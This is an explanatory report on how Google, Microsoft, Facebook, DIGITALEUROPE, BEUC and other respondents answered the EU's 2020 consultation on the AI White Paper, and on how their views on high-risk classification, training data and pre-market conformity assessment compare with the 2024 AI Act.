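# Technology industry submissions to the 2020 EU consultation on the AI White Paper

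## The Commission's proposal and the companies that answered it

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a White Paper on artificial intelligence and asked the public to comment on it. A White Paper is a non-binding document that sets out what the Commission thinks the EU should do in some field before it drafts a law. This one was an early step towards the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU's legislators adopted in 2024. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and several large technology trade associations replied while the main design choices for the law were still open.

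The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has two parts. The first, the "ecosystem of excellence", covers research, skills and funding, with a target of more than €20 billion of investment a year. The second, the "ecosystem of trust", outlines new rules, which caused most of the argument. Neither part covers military AI.

The Commission accepted that EU law on data protection, discrimination, consumer protection and product safety already applied to AI, but it saw gaps. Many AI systems are opaque, which makes breaches of the law hard to prove. Product safety law did not clearly cover stand-alone software, and it focused on products at the time of sale, even though software changes afterwards. The Commission also worried that member states would take separate approaches. Malta had a voluntary certification scheme, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called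 for five levels of regulation, ranging from no rules to a ban.

### How the scheme would have worked

The proposed requirements depended on whether a use of AI was high-risk. The Commission proposed two "cumulative criteria", meaning that a use had to meet both to count as high-risk. First, the use had to fall in a sector whose usual activities carry significant risks. The law would list these sectors exhaustively; the Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control and the courts. Second, the specific use within that sector had to be likely to cause significant risk. The Commission suggested judging this by whether the use could affect people's legal rights, injure or kill them, have consequences they could not reasonably avoid, or cause significant material or immaterial damage. Immaterial damage is harm other than physical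 injury or loss of property, such as loss of privacy or dignity.

The Commission added "exceptional instances" to this test, meaning uses that would count as high-risk in any sector. It named the use of AI in recruitment and in situations affecting workers' rights, and its use for remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance.

The Commission illustrated the test with a hospital's appointment-scheduling software. Healthcare counts as a risky sector, but a fault in the software would not normally do serious harm, so the new rules would not cover it. Software that looks for tumours in scans would presumably meet both criteria. A program that sorts job applications for a clothing retailer would not meet the sector criterion but would still count as high-risk, as an exceptional instance.

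A high-risk application would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, the information supplied with the system, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. Special rules would apply to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance in a public space by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database.

The Commission wanted each of these duties to fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. That might be the developer, which builds the system, or the deployer, which uses it and controls much of what happens later. Anyone offering AI products or services in the EU would have to comply, wherever they were based, which helps to explain why so many of the replies came from American firms and their associations.

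A high-risk system would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets legal requirements, before it went on sale. Checks made before a product reaches the market are called *ex ante*, and those made afterwards are called *ex post*. The EU already had conformity assessments for many goods, and the Commission wanted to use them for AI where they existed and set up similar ones where they didn't. An assessment could include testing, inspection or certification, and could cover the algorithms and the training data. Systems that keep learning in use might need several assessments.

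National authorities would monitor the market after systems were sold, relying on the documentation that companies had to keep and, where appropriate, testing systems themselves. A European network would help them share information and advise on standards.

Existing law alone would govern AI uses that were not high-risk. For these uses, the Commission suggested a voluntary label. A company could choose to meet the high-risk requirements, or a similar set written for the label, and then advertise that it had done so. The requirements would be binding on any company that joined.

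The Commission wrote most of the proposal in the conditional. It considered a prior assessment necessary "at this stage", and said only that outside bodies *could* carry it out. Facebook's *Collaborating on the future of AI governance in the EU* (2020) reads the proposal as calling for assessments by regulators or third-party auditors, which is a natural reading but stricter than the text requires. Companies were responding to an outline, and some of their objections apply to the most demanding version of it.

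### The consultation and its numbers

The consultation opened on the day the White Paper appeared. The Commission first set the deadline at 19 May, then extended it to 31 May and again to 14 June, according to Agence Europe's *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14* (2020).

The main way to reply was an online questionnaire in three parts, covering the investment plans, the options for regulation, and a separate Commission report on safety and liability. AmCham EU's *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a completed copy, filed by the American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union. Respondents rated concerns and possible requirements from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"), ticked boxes, and explained their answers in text fields, most of which were limited to 500 characters, or about 80 words. They could also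 upload a paper at the end.

The questionnaire's tick-box answers were imprecise. One option on enforcement was "a combination of ex-ante compliance and ex-post enforcement mechanisms", which did not specify who would do the checks before launch. AmCham EU wrote that it supported a combination, by which it meant that companies would assess themselves before launch and authorities would step in later. A consumer group that wanted outside inspectors could have ticked the same option. The written papers are therefore much better evidence on the disputed points than the percentages.

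Published totals for the consultation differ slightly. The usual figure is over 1,250 replies, which includes both survey submissions and standalone position papers, according to *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from AENEAS, an electronics industry association that took part. The European Commission elsewhere gives over 1,200 responses to the questionnaire, "as well as written input". *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), a statistical study of the replies, counts 1,216 contributions. The study is based on the questionnaire answers, so papers submitted separately probably account for the difference.

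Identifiable businesses sent a modest share of the replies. Tallberg and colleagues set aside 460 that gave no information about the sender, 119 from organisations outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. Foreign multinationals stayed in the sample if they reported an office in the EU. Companies and business associations sent 201 of the 505, and 52 of those 201 worked in technology. Businesses probably sent more than 201 replies in all, because the form let respondents withhold their names and some of the 460 may well be companies.

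The same study gives a rough idea of where business stood by averaging each respondent's ratings of six possible mandatory requirements. After statistical adjustment, business scored 4.18 out of 5, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations. Business was also less worried about AI in general, scoring 3.92 compared with 4.39 for academic institutions and 4.60 for non-governmental organisations, and the gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

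Businesses wanted laxer rules than the other respondents, but their score of 4.18 still falls between "important" and "very important". That score doesn't necessarily show much enthusiasm for regulation, because one of the six items was "clear liability and safety rules". A company could give that item a 5 because it wanted clarity, without wanting any new obligations.

### Who filed, and for whom they spoke

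Google filed 45 pages on 28 May, more than two weeks before the 14 June deadline. Its blog post from the same day, *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*, asks for a more nuanced definition of high-risk uses and for existing review procedures to cover AI where possible. Facebook filed on the day of the deadline. Microsoft published its response on 15 June but may have filed it earlier. Klynge's *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe* summarised Microsoft's requests, including a clear division of duties between developers and deployers. Klynge also wanted developers to be open about the limits and risks of their systems, and accepted that the law should require this, at least for high-risk uses, if they did not do it voluntarily.

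Three trade associations filed on Friday 12 June. DIGITALEUROPE (2020) represents the digital industry across Europe, and its members are companies and national associations. Its membership is broad, and it mentions large industrial firms analysing factory-floor data, start-ups working with hospitals, and companies with international supply chains. Bitkom is Germany's digital industry association. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is an American group of internet and technology companies. CCIA (2020) welcomed the risk-based approach and warned against "lengthy, bureaucratic" approval.

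AmCham EU, which represents American companies operating in Europe, submitted its questionnaire on 14 June and added a longer paper, *Supporting document to the consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). BSA (the Software Alliance), whose members are mainly business software companies, also filed in June.

Other respondents included the US Chamber of Commerce, whose submission Razis (2020) summarised on 18 June. Stolton (2020), in *Stakeholders weigh in on EU's future AI plans*, reported on replies from the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology lobby, and from two groups that wanted tougher rules, the digital rights organisation Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC.

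The industry papers are not independent of one another. Google and Facebook belonged to both CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE, Microsoft to both DIGITALEUROPE and BSA, and Bitkom was a member of DIGITALEUROPE. Some organisations were also linked through individuals, such as Jean-Marc Leclerc, who led IBM's EU affairs team. According to the biography that IBM (2023) printed with a later copy of one of its policy papers, Leclerc also chaired BSA's policy committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, was a vice-chair of AmCham EU's digital economy committee, and had been a policy director at DIGITALEUROPE from 2013 to 2015.

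None of this is improper, since trade associations exist to pool their members' views. But if DIGITALEUROPE, CCIA and AmCham EU all ask for the same thing, their submissions may reflect one position held by a few large members rather than three independent ones. Disagreements are more informative, because an association with a broad membership has good reason to smooth them over before it publishes.

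### Positions taken before the White Paper

The large companies had begun to make their case before the Commission published the White Paper. In January 2020 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, visited Brussels to talk about AI and called for its regulation in a newspaper article. That week Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the world "should not wait for the technology to mature" before regulating it, as CIO Dive reported. CCIA also sent the Commission a letter of recommendations that month.

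IBM's contribution was the most detailed. Hagemann and Leclerc (2020) set it out in *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* on 21 January, four weeks before the White Paper. By precision regulation they meant rules that vary with the risk of each use and with the company's role as "provider" or "owner" of the system, a split close to the Commission's developer and deployer. They wanted every such company to make an initial high-level assessment of the harm its system could do, based on the intended use, the users, how far they relied on the system, and how much of the work was automated. Higher-risk uses would need a detailed assessment that the company documented and kept available for audit.

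The other four points were that companies should appoint a lead official for AI ethics, disclose the purpose of their systems, be able to explain decisions that significantly affect individuals, and test for bias before and after release.

Much of IBM's proposal resembles the White Paper, including the focus on risk, the record-keeping and the division of duties. But IBM had no list of risky sectors, and companies would rate their own systems. For bias testing, IBM preferred agreed definitions, best practices and global standards to "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", and it suggested that governments give companies that certified to such standards some protection from liability. It also cited polling in which 70% of Europeans and 62% of Americans preferred a "precision regulation approach" for technology, while fewer than 10% in either place supported "broad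 regulation". The wording of the options probably contributed to this result.

Public searches do not turn up IBM's reply to the consultation, or one from BusinessEurope, the confederation of national business federations. The nearest substitutes from these two organisations are IBM (2021), a July 2021 submission on the draft AI Act, and BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021), a position paper dated 27 October 2021. Both papers respond to a full legal text, so they are only weak evidence of what either organisation thought in June 2020. BSA's *AI for Europe*, from December 2020, predates the Commission's draft law and discusses the White Paper directly.

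## Which uses of AI should count as high-risk

### What counts as AI

The Commission had to define AI before it could decide which uses were high-risk. The White Paper briefly described AI as "a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power", which is broad enough to cover a spreadsheet that flags late invoices.

Google objected that this wording "effectively puts all contemporary software potentially in scope" and asked for something narrower, according to Business Recorder's *Google cautions EU on AI rule-making*. Keidanren (2020), Japan's main business federation, also worried that the description would cover information systems that aren't opaque, though it conceded that there was still no precise definition that everyone accepts.

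DIGITALEUROPE suggested using an existing definition, either from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, or from the High-Level Expert Group, which advised the Commission and included DIGITALEUROPE. The OECD's definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The expert group's covers systems that take in data about their surroundings, interpret it and choose the best action towards a complex goal. The invoice spreadsheet would probably fall outside the expert group's definition, but it arguably makes a recommendation, so the OECD's might not have solved Google's problem. DIGITALEUROPE admitted that neither definition was likely to be perfect.

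Like Google, the consumer organisation BEUC (2020) complained that the description fitted almost any software, but it had the opposite worry, that companies would escape a loosely worded law by arguing that their product was not AI. It wanted the Commission to follow the expert group, and in many contexts to use the term "algorithmic decision-making" instead, which covers the whole process from collecting data to reaching a decision, whether or not the software learns.

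The breadth of the definition mattered less than Google's complaint suggests, because the White Paper would have put new duties only on high-risk uses. The invoice spreadsheet could count as AI and still carry no new duties. The definition would have mattered for risky uses of simple software, such as a scoring formula in a hospital or a job centre, because the rules would have applied only if the formula counted as AI.

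The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) adopted a definition close to the OECD's, which requires a system to infer from its input how to generate its output. The preamble rules out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which excludes the spreadsheet and probably the scoring formula.

### The sector and the use

The White Paper proposed treating an AI application as high-risk only if it was both in a listed sector and used in a way likely to create significant risks. DIGITALEUROPE found this test broadly workable. It wanted to keep the sector criterion to limit the scope of the law, but thought the specific use should count for more because uses within one sector vary so much. The Commission had already accepted much of this point, noting that a flaw in a hospital's appointment scheduling system would not normally pose a significant risk, even though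 healthcare could be a listed sector. DIGITALEUROPE went further and asked that the AI rules adopt the risk levels already set in sector laws, such as the law on medical devices.

Facebook made a narrower request, asking the Commission to define precisely which sectors and subsectors it considered high-risk. "Healthcare", for example, could mean a hospital ward, a fitness app or an insurer's billing department, and a company would want to know which. Both Facebook and DIGITALEUROPE proposed improving a sector-based test rather than abandoning it.

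On 10 September 2020, in a consultation held after the one on the White Paper, CCIA (2020) commented on the Commission's "roadmap" for the coming law. It recommended a narrow definition of high-risk that emphasised specific use cases "rather than blanket categories of technologies". This is an objection to regulating all facial recognition, for example, as a single class. CCIA's summary of the filing does not mention sectors.

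DIGITALEUROPE's sharpest criticism, made in a footnote, is that the second criterion is nearly circular, since under it a use is high-risk if it is likely to give rise to significant risks. BEUC called the definition "tautological". The charge is a little unfair, because the European Commission listed effects that could guide the judgement. But it offered them only as examples and set no threshold for how likely or serious the harm had to be.

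DIGITALEUROPE and BEUC agreed that the White Paper's test for high risk was circular, but they disagreed about who should decide whether a system is risky. DIGITALEUROPE concluded that everything depended on the risk assessment, and that developers and deployers should carry it out. BEUC wanted the law to name the concrete factors that make a system risky and public authorities to set the assessment method. It also wanted the results to be open to verification and challenge.

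### How to measure the risk

DIGITALEUROPE argued that risk assessments should consider the probability of harm as well as its severity. The same software used for the same purpose can be more or less dangerous depending on its task, how closely people supervise it and how well staff are trained. A scan-reading program that gives a radiologist a second opinion is less likely to hurt anyone than one that discharges patients without a doctor's review.

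Human oversight does affect how risky a system is, but it is an awkward test for deciding which systems the law covers, because a developer often doesn't know how a hospital, for example, will supervise its product. Oversight was also one of the proposed duties for high-risk systems, so a company that promised good oversight could argue that its system was no longer high-risk and that the duty to provide oversight didn't apply.

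DIGITALEUROPE also wanted the assessment to include the drawbacks of not using AI. If the rules made AI much harder to sell than older technology, buyers might choose a worse product because it was easier to get approved, or leave the work to people, who also make biased decisions. It warned against holding AI to much higher standards than other methods. Google made a similar point about medical diagnosis, where AI won't always be perfect but may still improve on existing practice.

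The argument is strongest in cases like diagnosis, where researchers can compare the errors of doctors and software on the same scans, and the patient gets both the benefit and the risk. It is weaker for CV screening, where the employer saves time but a mistake harms the applicant. A large benefit is a reason to keep the duties on high-risk systems reasonable, but it doesn't make a use less risky, and calling a use high-risk would not have banned it. BEUC warned that overstating the benefits of AI could itself do a lot of damage.

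The most contested phrase was "immaterial damage". DIGITALEUROPE wanted it excluded from the definition of risk because it could mean anything from economic loss to emotional distress and would require a subjective judgement in each case. Facebook also urged the Commission to avoid the term. Their concern about vagueness was reasonable, since a company can't easily predict whether a regulator will consider its product distressing.

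But many of the harms that worried the Commission most were immaterial, including loss of privacy, limits on free expression and discrimination in access to jobs. Deleting the phrase would not have excluded all of these, because the Commission's list separately mentioned uses with "legal or similarly significant effects" on a person's rights. A rejected job applicant might well have qualified under that heading. Small harms spread across many people, without a legal effect on any of them, would have been harder to cover. Facebook had an interest here because it uses AI to rank posts in its News Feed. Social media was not among the Commission's example sectors, but the Commission planned to review the list periodically.

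### The exceptional instances

The Commission gave recruitment, workers' rights and remote biometric identification as its exceptional instances of high-risk use. It added that it might consider "further specific applications affecting consumer rights" but did not name any, so a company selling to consumers could not tell whether it was covered.

DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission not to leave the exceptions open-ended, to use a transparent and evidence-based process for changing them, and to allow a transition period after each change. It did not ask the Commission to drop recruitment or biometric identification from them. Facebook objected more generally to broad, undefined exceptions.

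The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil-society groups, thought there were too few exceptions. In its opinion on the White Paper, adopted on 15 July 2020 by 207 votes to none with six abstentions, it asked for the employment exception to cover software used to evaluate and fire workers as well as hire them. It wanted the Commission to identify the characteristics that make a use of AI risky in any sector, instead of adding exceptions one at a time.

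### The case for wider rules

The European Economic and Social Committee's main objection was that a dangerous use of AI in a supposedly safe sector would escape high-risk classification. *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the committee's opinion, gave Facebook's political advertising as an example. Advertising looks like a low-risk sector and sorting news looks like a low-risk use, yet AI-generated fakes spread on Facebook can affect how people vote. The opinion also cited personalised pricing. The committee thought companies could use the sector criterion to get around the rules.

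BEUC considered regulation by sector "confusing and unsuitable". It asked why the law should treat two decisions made with the same techniques and the same faulty algorithm differently just because they were made in different sectors. Home assistants, social media feeds, music streaming and financial services would fall outside the Commission's example sectors, and BEUC worried that consumers would take this to mean these products and services were safe.

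BEUC also rejected the division of AI into high-risk uses and everything else. It wanted some basic duties, such as transparency, to apply to all AI, with stricter duties as the potential harm increased and bans where it was greatest. The Open Society European Policy Institute (2021), which campaigns for human rights, also argued against regulating only high-risk uses in its June 2020 submission. The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* described risk as a continuum and the proposed requirements as good design principles for any AI system. It also noted that a developer could have a product assessed for a low-risk sector and later repurpose it for a riskier one through a software update.

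These proposals would have caught more of the harmful uses, but they would also have made it harder for companies to work out their duties. A start-up making a music recommender, for example, would have had to apply a sliding scale instead of checking whether its product was on a list. The cumulative criteria had faults, but they would have let most companies quickly establish that their products were not high-risk.

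The Commission's figures suggest that business liked the idea of limiting new compulsory requirements to high-risk applications. Among industry and business respondents, 54.6% agreed with this limit, according to the Commission's summary as quoted by Science|Business (2020). Among all respondents, 42.5% wanted the limit and 30.6% were sceptical, as Wahl reports in *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*. Science|Business opened its article by misreading the 54.6% as a slim majority of companies in favour of new legislation for high-risk AI. A company that wanted no new rules could still agree that any new rules should be limited, and a company could agree with the limit while disliking the Commission's definition of high-risk.

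### What the AI Act did

The Act, as adopted in 2024, has no general sector criterion. Article 6 sets out two ways for a system to be high-risk. Under the first, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. These laws cover machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and vehicles, among other things.

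A system can also count as high-risk through the list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named under each area count. Some of the areas are sectors, but employment and biometrics apply across the whole economy. The White Paper treated these two as exceptional instances, while Annex III includes them as ordinary entries.

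Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it does not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This can apply where the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepares material for an assessment. The developer makes this judgement itself, but must document it and register the system. The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or performance at work.

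The table applies the three tests to the same systems. DIGITALEUROPE did not assess these systems, so its column is inferred from the criteria in its paper.

| System | White Paper | DIGITALEUROPE's criteria | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital appointment scheduling | Not high-risk, because the use is unlikely to do serious harm | Probably not high-risk, depending on the task and the supervision | Not normally high-risk, but emergency triage is |
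| Software that looks for tumours in scans | High-risk under both criteria | Depends on its risk class under medical device law | High-risk, because medical device law requires an outside assessment |
| CV screening for a clothing retailer | High-risk as an exceptional instance | High-risk if recruitment stays on a closed list of exceptions | High-risk under Annex III, with little room for exemption |

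Scheduling software is a less simple case than the Commission suggested. The Scottish Government observed that a booking system could cause a death by giving the wrong priority to a patient who needed life-saving treatment. The Act partly addresses this problem, since Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients. A cancer clinic's booking tool that ranks patients by urgency is harder to classify. It might count as a medical device if doctors rely on its ranking to make treatment decisions, and as ordinary office software otherwise.

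Under both the Act and DIGITALEUROPE's criteria, medical device law determines whether using AI on the scans is high-risk. That law normally requires an outside assessment of software that informs a diagnosis, so both give the same answer as the White Paper.

The exemption is limited in some areas, as the CV tool shows. A program that only converts CVs into a standard format performs a narrow procedural task and could be exempt, but one that scores applicants is almost certainly profiling them, so it stays high-risk even if a manager reads every score.

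Article 6 still leaves room for disagreement, and the Commission consulted again in 2025 on how to apply it. AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025) is a completed form from a financial markets association, dated 18 July. BSA (2025), filed a day earlier, asked for a system's intended purpose to remain the key factor. It warned that vague definitions could cause low-risk everyday business tools to be classified as high-risk, a concern similar to the one DIGITALEUROPE and Facebook raised in 2020.

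The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) followed on 19 May 2026, with practical examples. Companies and others had until 23 June to comment, according to the law firm CMS's note *EU Commission opens public discusson on draft guidelines* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in the part on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

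### Did the submissions shape the law?

The AI Act resembles DIGITALEUROPE's paper in several ways. It classifies specific uses, has a definition of AI close to the OECD's, treats risk as a combination of probability and severity, and relies on a list that the Commission can change only by a set procedure. These similarities alone do not show that industry got what it asked for.

BEUC and the European Economic and Social Committee attacked the sector criterion much harder than industry did, and DIGITALEUROPE wanted to keep it. If its removal reflects anyone's influence, it is more likely that of BEUC and the Committee than that of industry. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had already proposed a risk scale that ignored sector before the consultation.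 Their own review of the evidence for the European Commission found that the risks of AI depend heavily on the context and the specific use. Any of these could have led the drafters to Annex III.

The other similarities between the submissions and the final law are no better as evidence of industry influence. Combining probability with severity is a standard way to define risk in safety regulation. The White Paper had already proposed an exhaustive list with periodic reviews, although its list was of sectors. Facebook took part in the expert group that helped develop the OECD's AI principles. If industry influenced the definition of AI, it may have done so there, before the White Paper existed, and comparing the submissions with the final law would not reveal it.

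The requests that industry made and its critics opposed are more informative, and industry had mixed success with them. It failed to get immaterial harm excluded, and the Act's preamble expressly includes it. It also failed to confine new duties to high-risk uses, because the Act bans some practices outright and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The Act does take the benefits of AI into account, but mainly as one factor when the Commission considers changing Annex III.

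The EU's legislators added Article 6(3), which lets developers judge for themselves whether a listed system is high-risk, during the negotiations that followed the Commission's 2021 proposal. It is the best candidate for a real industry success, but lobbying during those negotiations is a more likely explanation for it than anything filed in June 2020.

The same method would also make the critics look influential. The European Economic and Social Committee asked for rules on software that evaluates and fires workers, and Annex III of the Act covers such software. The Committee also wanted emotion detection kept out of workplaces, and the Act bans it there except for medical and safety reasons. BEUC complained that the White Paper had overlooked credit scoring, which Annex III also lists.

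Renda and colleagues screened 408 position papers and analysed 6,667 free-text answers for the Commission. Arguments in the submissions could have reached the drafters this way, but that does not show that they changed the drafters' minds. More convincing evidence would be successive drafts in which the wording changed after a particular filing or meeting, in a direction that nobody else had suggested.

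## Training data rules and checks before a system is sold

The White Paper proposed requiring companies to train high-risk AI systems on suitable data, keep records of how they did so, and have the systems pass a check before selling them. Industry criticised all three requirements, but most of its counter-proposals concerned the check.

### The data and the records

Training data is the set of examples a machine-learning system learns from, such as scans labelled "tumour" or "no tumour". The Commission wanted the data to give "reasonable assurances" that the product would be safe, for instance by covering all the scenarios needed to avoid dangerous situations. It also wanted companies to take reasonable steps against unlawful discrimination, which could mean using data that adequately represented both sexes and different ethnic groups. On privacy, it mostly pointed to existing law, above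 all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Companies would have had to record which data they used, its main characteristics and how they selected it. They would also have had to document how they programmed, trained and tested the system and, in "certain justified cases", keep the data sets themselves. Authorities could ask to see all of this for a limited period, with protection for trade secrets where necessary. An inspector could then trace a bad decision back, which is hard with an opaque system if nobody has recorded what it learned from.

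The Commission suggested that a company whose system failed because of its training data could fix it by, for example, "re-training the system in the EU". It did not explain why the location mattered, and moving a data set to a European server does not improve the data. The Commission may have been thinking of systems trained on data from people unlike those they would be used on in Europe, such as a diagnostic tool trained only on patients from American hospitals, but better data would solve that problem wherever the training took place.

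### Could companies comply?

Foo reports in *Google Urges EU to Use Current Laws, Not New Ones* that Google argued mandatory training-data requirements would clash with privacy and copyright law and slow the use of AI in crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Facebook also saw tensions with data protection and intellectual property law.

The conflict with data protection law is clearest for ethnicity. To find out whether a CV-screening program treats ethnic minorities fairly, a company needs to know which applicants belong to one. But the GDPR forbids companies from processing sensitive data such as ethnic origin unless an exception applies. It also requires them to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to gather broad data and keep it for inspectors. Copyright could cause a similar problem if a company's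 licence allowed it to train on a set of pictures but not to store copies for years or give them to an authority.

Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) replied in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* that companies could and should use broad data while respecting both the GDPR and copyright. The group included Cambridge researchers, and the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published the response. They suggested that a system's data sets, taken together, should represent the relevant groups, and thought that testing the finished system would often be enough without inspecting the data.

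That would ease the conflict, but it wouldn't solve the problem with ethnicity, because a fairness test also needs cases where the tester knows the person's ethnic origin. Google and Facebook made a valid point here, but it is a better argument for writing an exception into the law than for dropping the data requirements.

Facebook also had technical concerns about some of the requirements, and parts of the wording were hard to take literally. Nobody can list "all relevant scenarios" that a driverless car will meet. The Commission also wanted outcomes to be reproducible, but Belfield and colleagues pointed out that most AI systems are not deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. They supported the requirements and asked for clear benchmarks. DIGITALEUROPE wanted developers and deployers to set their own reasonable accuracy levels as part of their risk assessments. Either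 approach would have made the duties more practical, but a company that sets its own accuracy level can set it too low, and an inspector would struggle to prove that without a benchmark.

### One list of duties for unlike systems

DIGITALEUROPE also objected to applying one list of countermeasures to every high-risk system, and gave two examples. In the first, a system works worse for some racial groups because a company trained it on data that wasn't diverse enough. The law could address this by setting minimum accuracy levels for different ethnic and demographic groups. In the second, a machine learning system predicts collisions and disruptions on a production line. Accuracy by ethnic group is largely irrelevant to that system, so it needs different safeguards.

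The objection is fair if aimed at a rigid checklist, but the Commission had not quite proposed one. Its data requirements treated safety and discrimination separately, and the collision detector would mainly have needed data covering enough kinds of collision. The two examples also overlap, because if the detector uses cameras to spot workers near a machine, it matters whether the training pictures include people of different heights and skin colours.

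DIGITALEUROPE proposed making each duty, including retraining and record-keeping, depend on the outcome of a risk assessment. This is sensible for retraining but riskier for record-keeping, because a company that underestimated its risks would also keep fewer of the records that could show its mistake.

### How the check would have worked

The Commission did not set out the conformity assessment as a sequence, but its proposals fit together roughly like this:

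1. The company establishes that the use is high-risk and which duties fall on it rather than on its customers.
2. It finds the right procedure. Software that reads scans would go through the existing assessment for medical devices. CV-screening software had no equivalent, so the EU might have to create one.
3. An assessor examines the system, and possibly also the methods the company used to build and test it. The Commission accepted that some duties, such as giving buyers information, don't suit a check before sale.
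4. If the system fails, the company corrects the fault, for instance by retraining.
5. After the system goes on sale, national authorities monitor it.
6. If the system keeps learning, it may have to go through the assessment again.

The assessor could be a "notified body", an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check products against EU rules. Companies from outside the EU could use a notified body or, if their country had a mutual recognition agreement with the EU, a designated body there.

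The Commission didn't say how much a system had to change before it needed another assessment. A developer that updates its scan-reading software twice a year might tolerate a new check each time, but a program that balances load on an electricity grid and adjusts itself every night would change again before the assessor finished.

### Delay, cost and duplication

Facebook said that prior checks by regulators or outside auditors would overburden developers and significantly harm innovation. DIGITALEUROPE said that companies develop software quickly and update it often, so testing before release could delay software more than physical products. But its warning was about low-risk software in particular, and the Commission wanted to check only high-risk systems.

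Google argued that an assessment before sale relies on forecasts of how people will use a system, rather than on evidence of how they use it. Any check before sale has this limit. For example, a hospital may give software that reads medical scans to staff with less training than the developer expected. But this limit is mainly a reason to check again later, which the Commission also proposed.

DIGITALEUROPE thought that expensive and repeated assessments would be prohibitive for smaller companies. Belfield and colleagues argued instead that self-assessment would put small firms at a disadvantage, because each would have to build its own system for it. Neither submission gave figures. A company facing an outside assessor still has to test its product and prepare the documents, so an outside assessment probably costs more overall than self-assessment unless someone subsidises it. The Commission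 had suggested some support for small firms through its Digital Innovation Hubs, local centres that help companies adopt technology. Belfield and colleagues wanted the testing centres themselves to advise companies before, during and after the assessment.

Industry's complaint about duplication was strongest in healthcare. Makers of many AI medical devices already had to send a notified body their technical documentation, including results of tests against reference data and a plan for monitoring the device after sale. DIGITALEUROPE wanted any AI requirements added to procedures like this. The Commission had already said much the same, so the disagreement was about uses such as recruitment, where no procedure existed.

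### What industry offered instead

Google recommended expanding existing reviews to cover AI. It thought high-risk uses that no current regulation obviously covered were "(probably) rare", and for these it wanted guidance on the care companies should take in development. Companies would then assess their own systems before launch and document the risks and what they had done about them, possibly with further scrutiny afterwards. Google's estimate seems optimistic, because recruitment was one of the Commission's examples of a use that is always high-risk, and employers did not need a regulator's approval to buy screening software.

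Facebook wanted to copy the GDPR's approach, in which companies assess the risks of their own data processing and regulators intervene if a company doesn't do this properly or doesn't reduce the risks it finds. A company has to consult the regulator beforehand only if a high risk remains after its precautions, so in most cases nobody outside the company reads the assessment unless there is an investigation.

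The GDPR's record was already in dispute. In *Submission to the European Commission on "White Paper on AI"*, Kak, Richardson and Dobbe (2020) of the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, wrote that the GDPR's reliance on self-assessment had left significant loopholes and given companies too little guidance. Their criticism was informed by the views of two digital rights organisations, EDRi and Access Now, rather than by a measurement of how well the GDPR had worked.

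DIGITALEUROPE went furthest in moving attention away from individual products. It preferred to encourage good internal governance, such as early risk assessments and trained staff responsible for them. A voluntary scheme could then certify the company's process for developing and running AI, so that new versions of a product would not each need a new assessment. This would address the case of the grid program that changes every night. But a company can follow a good process and still produce a biased system, and certifying the process would not reveal the bias.

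If the EU did require new conformity assessments, DIGITALEUROPE wanted companies to carry them out themselves, and only where there was a serious risk of significant harm to health and safety. Under its proposal, authorities could ask for documents if they suspected a breach. Taken literally, the health and safety limit would have exempted CV-screening software from any new assessment, since a rejected applicant suffers no physical harm.

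Microsoft's proposal was less specific. Klynge argued that risks to safety and risks to fundamental rights need different rules and different compliance regimes. A good reason to separate them is that an assessor can test before sale how often a scan reader misses tumours, but whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on who applies and what the employer does with the scores. Klynge also asked that compliance costs not keep products off the market where AI would make them safer. The regime for rights would not have to be lighter, but Klynge's summary did not say who would do the checks under either regime.

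### The case for outside checks

Belfield and colleagues urged the Commission not to drop or weaken independent assessment before sale. They argued that developers are often not experts in the harm their systems could do, and that dedicated centres could build this expertise. They also said that companies shouldn't be "marking their own homework", citing failures of self-assessment at Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon.

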